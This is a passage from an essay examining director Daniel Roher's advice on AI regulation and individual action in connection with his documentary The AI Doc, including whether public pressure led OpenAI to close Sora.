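His other reply, that more films about AI are welcome, gets some support from Screen Anarchy's review of *The AI Doc* (2026), which recommends watching it as a double feature with *Ghost in the Machine*. A viewer who did that would hear most of what *The AI Doc* leaves out. But the reply doesn't answer Veatch, who told Filmmaker that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin" because both take superintelligence seriously. She thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, and if she is right, every extra film that treats it as real makes matters worse. AI's progress has made that view hard to defend. Her worry about who gets heard is easier to agree with. When Bui's article came out in March, *The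 AI Doc* was about two weeks from opening in cinemas and *Ghost in the Machine* had no distributor, so most of the moms and dads Roher wanted to reach could only have seen his film.

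## Regulation and what ordinary people can do

Roher doesn't trust AI companies to restrain themselves, so he wants governments and the public to restrain them. He has said much more about what the public should do than about what governments should do.

### "Common sense" policies

Roher recommended "common sense" policies on The Oprah Podcast. He used the phrase again with Mashable, suggesting that people find out which parties and candidates support common-sense regulation and guardrails. He doesn't appear to have backed any named bill, agency or treaty.

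Someone who wants companies to publish safety reports can call that "common sense", and so can someone who wants the government to approve every powerful model before its release, so the phrase doesn't help a voter choose between them. Roher asks people to vote on this issue, so he needs to give them some idea of what to vote for, though it would be unfair to expect a film director to draft legislation.

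He is more specific about individual disputes. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its AI for mass surveillance, and the US government retaliated by designating the company a supply chain risk. Roher called Anthropic's limits "very reasonable". He accused Altman of something close to bad faith for publicly supporting them and then making his own deal with the Pentagon. He also applauds the New York Times for suing AI companies over their use of its material. He evidently favours some limits on what armies and governments do with AI, and on what companies may train it on. Congress could write such limits into law, but his examples are of a company and a newspaper standing up for themselves.

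Roher told Bui that he votes for politicians who are "proactive" about AI, and added, "I don't want this to become politicized, but inevitably it will be." He probably means he doesn't want the parties to take opposite sides. That is sensible, since a law that only one party supports may not outlast the next election. But voters can only reward the better candidate if the candidates differ. His two wishes are most compatible if both parties compete to do more about AI.

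### What the film proposes

The film goes further than Roher does in interviews. According to TechRepublic, it argues for four things, each with a familiar rationale:

- International coordination, so that no country has to choose between slowing down and falling behind.
- Corporate transparency, so that outsiders can check what companies say about their models.
- Legal accountability, so that a company pays for the harm its products do.
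- Adaptive regulation, because lawmakers can't predict what models will be able to do in two years.

By December 2026 US law covered only a little of this. An executive order had introduced a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to Hogan Lovells' *The narrowing window for AI policy*. California required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of the three major proposals in Congress described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

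The film compares its proposals with the effort to manage nuclear technology in the mid-20th century. That history shows that rival states can agree on limits even when they deeply distrust each other. The timing is less reassuring, because the main treaties came long after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Latina Media Co's *"The AI Doc" Wants Hope in the Age of Machines* makes a similar point about US environmental law. The reviewer agrees that governments should regulate AI but finds the film hesitant about the political will and enforcement this takes. She recalls that the US created the Environmental Protection Agency only after the damage from industry had become undeniable. People can clean up a river after it has been polluted, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pass a law.

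### Roher's advice to individuals

When Mashable asked Roher for one or two things a worried person could do, he began with "Educate yourself. Use the software." He wants people to learn what AI can do and then decide what they do and don't want to use it for. He was more specific with Bui, suggesting that people ask what they want a tool for, how it will empower them and how it might replace them.

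This is a good habit, mainly because it makes people think before they adopt something. But the answer depends on whose job they have in mind. Using AI for research empowers Roher, but another writer might have paid an assistant to do that work. Everyone in an office could truthfully say AI empowers them while the office stops hiring juniors.

He also advises people to choose which companies they pay. *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Roher cancelled his own ChatGPT subscription after OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal. This is the clearest indication of which companies he meant when he told Bui that he supports some more than others.

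The direct financial effect of such a boycott would be small. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month left, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* puts the investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026 at $110 billion, more than 450 times as much. The cancellations would still hurt OpenAI by more than the lost revenue, because investors pay for growth and would notice customers leaving for a rival. Roher is modest about his own efforts, and told Ostrovsky that he is trying to "just ever so slightly bend the arc of this thing".

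Roher gave his advice about work after Winfrey asked what he thought of the companies' control over AI, "especially in terms of regulation". He agreed that she was right to be concerned, then said that teachers, truck drivers, dentists and plumbers should think critically about how AI enters their workplaces and make sure that they set the standards for its use. Winfrey interrupted to ask, "Well, how are we going to do that?" She said they were "just some regular people". Roher answered, "It's collective action."

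The answer is a bit quick, because these four people have very different amounts of power:

- A dentist who owns a practice could decide tomorrow that AI may flag problems on an X-ray but that a human makes the diagnosis, and that patients will know about it.
- A self-employed plumber has the same freedom and less need of it, since a chatbot can write the quotes but can't yet get under the sink.
- A teacher can set rules for one classroom, but the school or district usually buys the software and writes the policy, so she would have to persuade colleagues and then administrators.
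- A truck driver can't do much alone. The decision that matters most is whether the company buys trucks that drive themselves, and the driver doesn't make it.

Roher told Mashable that AI can "certainly" drive a truck already, so in his view the driver is in the most danger of the four and has the least say. For drivers, "collective action" would have to mean something like a union. Hollywood's writers showed that this can work when they went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won contract limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting.

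Even perfect workplace rules would only govern how people use AI. They wouldn't affect what OpenAI or Google builds next, which is closer to what Winfrey asked about.

Roher's last piece of advice is to refuse cynicism, which he called "the only wrong answer" when talking to Mashable. A decent argument for this, which he doesn't spell out, is that if everyone believes public pressure is useless, nobody applies any, and the belief comes true. But people can doubt a particular tactic without being cynical, like a campaigner who switches from boycotts to lawsuits because the boycotts aren't working.

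### Did public pressure close Sora?

Roher gave Engadget the example of Sora to show that pressure works. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the video app. About a week later, Roher said the company at least had the decency to retract it, "but only after public condemnation".

Public criticism changed what people could do with Sora. OpenAI launched the app in September 2025, and users were soon making fake videos of real people, including the dead. In October, the company paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). According to AP (2026), OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. Altman also changed the app's copyright controls after Hollywood studios, unions and stars protested.

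It had less success against the app itself. On 10 November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen sent Altman a letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025). OpenAI kept the app running and, in December, made a deal to put more than 200 Disney characters on it. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, the company published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards one day before announcing the app's closure. This suggests that critics had not persuaded it to close the app.

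OpenAI said it was closing the Sora app to narrow its focus and save its chips and staff for other work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. "It's always about compute," Altman said in a podcast interview that TheWrap quotes. OpenAI's help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, gives 26 April as the closing date but no reason.

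Independent reporting mostly supports OpenAI's account, and it deserves more weight than the company's own statements because OpenAI has an obvious motive for not admitting that its critics won. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products and that neither the bills nor the copyright problems drove the decision. Field reports in The Verge that Sora used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it was behind its competitors. Downloads had fallen 45% by January.

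The best support for Roher is the point in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) that Sora was also creating legal and reputational risk before a possible stock market listing. Public anger was part of that risk, so it may have made the decision to close Sora easier, but there is no good evidence that it caused the closure. OpenAI would probably have closed an unprofitable Sora even without critics, and probably would have kept it running despite them if it had been popular and profitable.

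Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that fights deceptive AI, told The Verge that he was angry because things seem to change only for business reasons. He did not claim a victory, though he had good reason to.

The example has another problem, because Altman said that OpenAI needed Sora's computing power for its next generation of "automated researchers and companies". The closure was good news for somebody worried mainly about deepfakes, whatever the motive, but it may have been bad news for somebody worried about the AI race, because OpenAI moved chips from generating video to making AI more capable.

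### Can small actions add up?

The main objection to Roher's advice is that personal choices do very little against a race among companies and states. Even a real victory over Sora would not answer that objection. A customer who leaves one AI company usually goes to another. Investors can keep a company going through years of losses, and governments want the technology for their armies whether or not the public buys it.

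Roher's reply is that many small parts add up to a powerful force. Elections work like that, and so do markets.

But this reasoning suits some problems better than others. Roher told Mashable that acting on AI is harder than changing your light bulbs or driving less. Each skipped car journey prevents a little pollution, even if nobody else joins in. Existential risk from AI doesn't shrink in the same way, because millions of cancelled subscriptions make little difference if one company still builds a superintelligence that it can't control. To reduce this risk, small actions have to lead to a rule that binds everyone in the race to build it.

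Roher doesn't say who would put the parts together, or what they should demand. His advice might lead one person to use AI more in order to understand it, another to move a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a third to refuse to watch films made with AI. All three could feel that they were taking part, but a senator couldn't tell from their actions what they wanted. People in large groups are also tempted to leave the work to others, since everyone benefits from safer AI whether or not they helped to get it.

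A better example than Sora came up on Winfrey's show after Roher had left the call. When a girl named Elliston was 14, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and eight friends and shared them on social media. The police said they could do nothing. Her mother went to their congressman and, after months, reached a senator. Her efforts led to the Take It Down Act, a national law that makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them.

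A family that wouldn't give up, a narrow demand and a politician who could act on it were enough to get this law passed, without the support of millions of people. The demand was unusually easy to support, since almost nobody will defend fake nude pictures of children. Limits on the most powerful models would be harder to win because they would deny the richest companies in the world what they want most, and other countries would have to agree to them. The law shows that ordinary people can win rules about AI, but it isn't evidence that they can slow the AI race.

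Roher also cited the copyright lawsuits against AI companies, which he described to Mashable as collective action. The lawsuits have the coordination that his general advice lacks, because a plaintiff asks a court for something definite. But the New York Times, one of the plaintiffs, is a large company protecting its own property, and most teachers and plumbers have nothing comparable to sue over. His other evidence of a public pushback, that he could "sense it in the ether", is hard to check.

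Tristan Harris told Democracy Now! that the AI race changes once the competitors are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other. If so, public education would have a purpose, since leaders who understood the danger might want a deal. They would also need some way to check that the other side was keeping it, because without one, each side could share the fear and still race.

### The "Get Involved" site

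The film has a website for people who want to act, called The AI Doc Get Involved. Mashable sent its readers there at the end of Roher's interview. Before the release, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc Opens Friday* directed people to the site for tickets and information, and called the clarity the film provides "just the first step".

The Center for Humane Technology, Harris and Raskin's organisation, has a page about the film that offers viewers a discussion guide, a policy report called the AI Roadmap and a campaign to join, the Human Movement. The report and the campaign share seven principles, including that companies should have to show a product is safe before releasing it to the public and that countries should agree on limits to AI. This gives people someone to coordinate them and something to ask for. This is the interviewees' programme, though, and Roher doesn't appear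 to have endorsed it point by point.

The page lists allies including the Center for AI Safety, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and a group of engaged Buddhists. An alliance this broad is close to the non-partisan effort that Roher wants, but its members may agree more easily on principles than on a bill. "AI should not automate away meaningful work", for instance, could mean a tax, a ban or a retraining scheme, and the allies might well disagree about which.

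Ostrovsky reports that after making the film, the producer Ted Tremper became interim executive director of the Creators' Coalition on AI. The coalition tries to unite a narrower group, the creative industry, in dealing with the big technology companies. Its members at least share a trade, and some have unions.

### How Roher applies the advice to his own films

Roher has the most control over AI in his own work, and his advice there is fairly precise. He uses AI for research, but he and Tyrell kept it out of the film's handmade animation. Tyrell told POV that small human mistakes feel warmer and connect better with an audience. In the scene where Roher panics in front of his parents, the film runs quickly through his own drawings. In Roher's terms, an AI generator would have replaced something there, because the drawings are meant to show what was going on in his head.

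Roher doesn't want to ban AI from documentaries. He told POV that viewers should understand what they are looking at, and that passing off something artificial as authentic should be as taboo as plagiarism. His example was Morgan Neville, who got into trouble over an AI version of Anthony Bourdain's voice in his documentary about the chef. Roher is more open to AI material if it makes sense as an artistic choice and "a big marker on screen" identifies it.

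This is the easiest of Roher's proposals to apply, because anyone can watch a film and see whether the label is there. Tyrell mentioned *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a series that recreated Warhol's voice with AI and put a disclaimer at the beginning. Someone who sees only a clip online would miss that disclaimer, so a marker that stays on screen for as long as the AI material lasts is safer.

Labels prevent deception but don't protect jobs, because a labelled film can still be made without a camera crew. Tyrell pointed to Darren Aronofsky's *On This Day…1776* as a work made entirely with AI. He expects audiences to decide whether such films become taboo, stay a niche or take over.
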